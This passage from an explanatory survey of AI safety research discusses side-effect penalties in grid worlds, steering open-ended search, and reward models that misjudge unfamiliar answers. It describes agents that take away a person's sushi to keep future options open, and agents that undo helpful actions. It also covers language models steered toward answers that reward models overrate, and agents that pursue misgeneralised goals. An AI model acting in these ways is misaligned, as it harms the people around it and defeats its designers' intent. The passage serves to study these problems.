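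The auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states, much like the white-noise prior over tasks. That prior led zero-shot agents to learn very narrow features, but here as few as five random reward functions prevented side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's prospects on very different tasks tend to be correlated. This is perhaps unsurprising in small worlds with one crate or one switch, but in a large office, five random rewards might be a very poor measure of whether the agent has deleted somebody's files.

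Someone still has to choose $\lambda$. When it was above 1 in these experiments, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and all the auxiliary tasks with it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs and allows other scores in place of attainable values. Its guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for frequent small harms but less reassuring when the first bad outcome could be irreversible.

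### Rewarding an agent for leaving future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar safeguard by a different argument. Side effects matter, they suggest, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't then put flowers in the vase. They therefore add a reward for being able to do an unknown next task:

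$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. The researchers give every state the same probability. $V_i^*(s)$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal, or 0 if it can't get there. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count.

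Training an agent to be ready for unknown tasks comes close to rewarding power, and it creates a problem when people are around. Suppose a person is about to eat a plate of sushi. Once the sushi is gone, the agent can't do any future task that involves it, so the agent has a reason to take the plate away.

Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a *baseline policy*, which describes what happens by default, such as the agent doing nothing. They imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline since the start and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, this replaces $V_i^*(s)$ with

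$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the real agent needs and $n'$ the number the imagined one needs. If the person eats the sushi by default, the imagined agent never reaches any goal that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Now suppose that a task with the vase would take the imagined agent four steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The real agent gets 0.66 if it also needs four steps, 0.53 if it needs six, and 0 if it has broken the vase. It still gets 0.66 if it needs only two, so it has no reason to put itself in a better position than the default.

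The next table shows the average number of times per episode that agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect in the other grid worlds. The last two are versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which an agent collecting coins can get boxes permanently stuck. The reversibility agent got its extra reward for being able to return to the starting state.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
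|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility stopped helping once the main task required an irreversible action, because the agent had then lost that reward and had no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, and the approximation that could handle it still caused about one side effect per episode, down from three. Even that puzzle was tiny compared with a real workplace.

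The two research groups disagree about the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object to AUP's step-by-step comparison, using the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. Once the door is open, comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing from then on gives it no reason to close the door, because the vase would break in that case too. Comparing them with never having acted would give it a reason, but that comparison made an AUP agent put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their version removes the incentive to interfere only in deterministic worlds, and they leave the choice of baseline to later work.

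Doing nothing isn't always a sensible default either. If a car moving at speed stops steering, it will crash, so a step-by-step comparison would treat the crash as normal. Both methods also have a more basic limitation, which is that they protect the agent's own ability to do tasks. An agent that reads someone's private letters and puts them back may leave every future task as easy as before, so it receives almost no penalty. The methods can reduce physical damage that nobody thought to list, but people still have to specify other kinds of harm.

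### Steering an open-ended search

Side-effect penalties assume that a designer has given the agent a task, but open-ended searches have no target result, so designers can influence the outcome only indirectly. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control to avoid reproducing.

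In ordinary training, the designer tries to make the reward match the desired result. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds, and who has to balance control against creativity. A government that controls what scientists study and share will slow discovery, but one that allows everything may end up with new weapons.

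They don't regard every departure from the original reward as a failure. Much of what people value, such as justice, love and intellectual work, doesn't maximise reproduction. Most safety research, by contrast, tries to keep a system's goals close to what its designers intended. People may be glad they outgrew evolution's incentives, but nothing ensures that an AI system that outgrew its original reward would adopt goals that suit people.

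The biological evidence on whether open-ended evolution can be steered is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and foxes became tame within 30 generations of selection. But attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have often gone badly. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological harm without helping with the problem they were meant to solve. These cases suggest that reshaping the products of an open-ended process may be easier than predicting what a new product will do once released, though they are too few to establish a rule.

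Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that open-ended systems are unpredictable because open-endedness, by definition, requires novelty. They argue that this makes it difficult to know beforehand whether what a system produces will be safe. In their example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might eventually find the recipe for a dangerous virus.

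The argument that unpredictable products make a system's safety unpredictable is too hasty. A Go player can't foresee AlphaGo's next move but can be sure that it will be legal. Safety depends on how much harm the system's products could do. POET can keep surprising its designers with new obstacle courses without endangering anyone, because its walkers exist only in a simulation. A system that designs molecules or writes software has fewer such limits, so the argument is stronger for such systems.

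Sheth and colleagues add that tests of an open-ended system can go out of date, because its abilities and goals may keep changing. Agents that are harmless individually may also cause one another to behave harmfully. They describe a trade-off in which a system can't have high safety, speed and novelty at once. A drug-discovery system might run more slowly to allow careful checking, while more risk could be acceptable in a system that makes art.

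Their proposed remedies include:

- people who review new products and decide which ones the search may build on, with cheaper automatic checks referring difficult cases to them
- a second open-ended system that develops alongside the first and looks for dangers in what it produces
- limits on how far each new product may depart from known ones, or on how complicated it may be
- fixed rules that rule out some products altogether, and simulations that keep the rest away from the real world

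These proposals are untested. Human review works only while people can understand the products, and a second open-ended system could be as unpredictable as the first. Limiting complexity helps reviewers keep up but loses some of the novelty that open-ended search is meant to produce. Keeping the search in a simulation is the most dependable of these options, but it only postpones the decision about what to release.

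Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would show how much control is possible. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random events. If the copies produce similar agents, early tests will be more informative. In another experiment, a novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the search has to rule out some behaviours before trying them. A developer would want the same ability in a system that might find a dangerous virus.

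Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the view that such work should wait until open-ended systems are capable of serious harm, since early restrictions could hold back useful research. Simulations that need little compute can answer some of these questions without restricting anyone, so there is little reason to delay those experiments. The unsettling reasoning from one of the *Absolute Zero* models also suggests that developers should examine how these systems reason, not only whether their answers are correct.

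### Judging answers of a new kind

Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* to train language models to behave well. People compare pairs of answers to a range of requests, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They must choose which requests to use, so this training also depends on an assumed distribution of tasks.

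Lehman and colleagues point out that the problem also affects the reward model. If the language model finds an original way to do something, its answer may be unlike any the reward model has scored. They propose adding problems with unusual but objectively correct solutions to existing tests of reward models, to check whether the models recognise good answers that are unfamiliar. The same concern applies when the feedback comes from a language model instead of people.

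A reward model's scores can be too low or too high. Suppose people have compared only rooms with food, light or both, and the reward model has learned to add one point for each. A new room that has neither but contains a cure for the agent's illness scores 0, and one with food, light and a gas leak scores 2. The proposed test is designed to find the first kind of error, which causes good ideas to be missed. The second is more dangerous, because training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. To find such errors, testers would also need harmful answers that look good in unfamiliar ways. These are harder to collect, because it is often less clear whether an answer is harmful than whether it is correct.

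Lehman and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should help systems recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them during use, rather than try to anticipate every change a system might face. For example, a reward model could refer an answer to a person instead of scoring it, but only if it can detect that the answer is unfamiliar.

Thorstad is more optimistic about how well values carry over to new tasks. He accepts that simple agents can learn the wrong goal. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he argues that such mistakes become rarer and less serious as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as they do in people. A language model that has learned from text on almost every subject can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake.

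As evidence, Thorstad describes a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. This shows that the model didn't interpret the instruction in the crudest possible way, which answers the old worry that AI systems would.

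Thorstad's test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The tumour scenario comes from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the model's training data may well have included it or discussions of it. Thorstad also asked the model what it would do, and a system can describe the right action without taking it. Researchers discovered that the mouse had learned to run to the corner of the maze, where the cheese usually was, only when they moved the cheese and watched. An equivalent test for a language model would give it real work of a kind missing from its safety training, make a harmful shortcut available without mentioning it, and check whether the model takes it.
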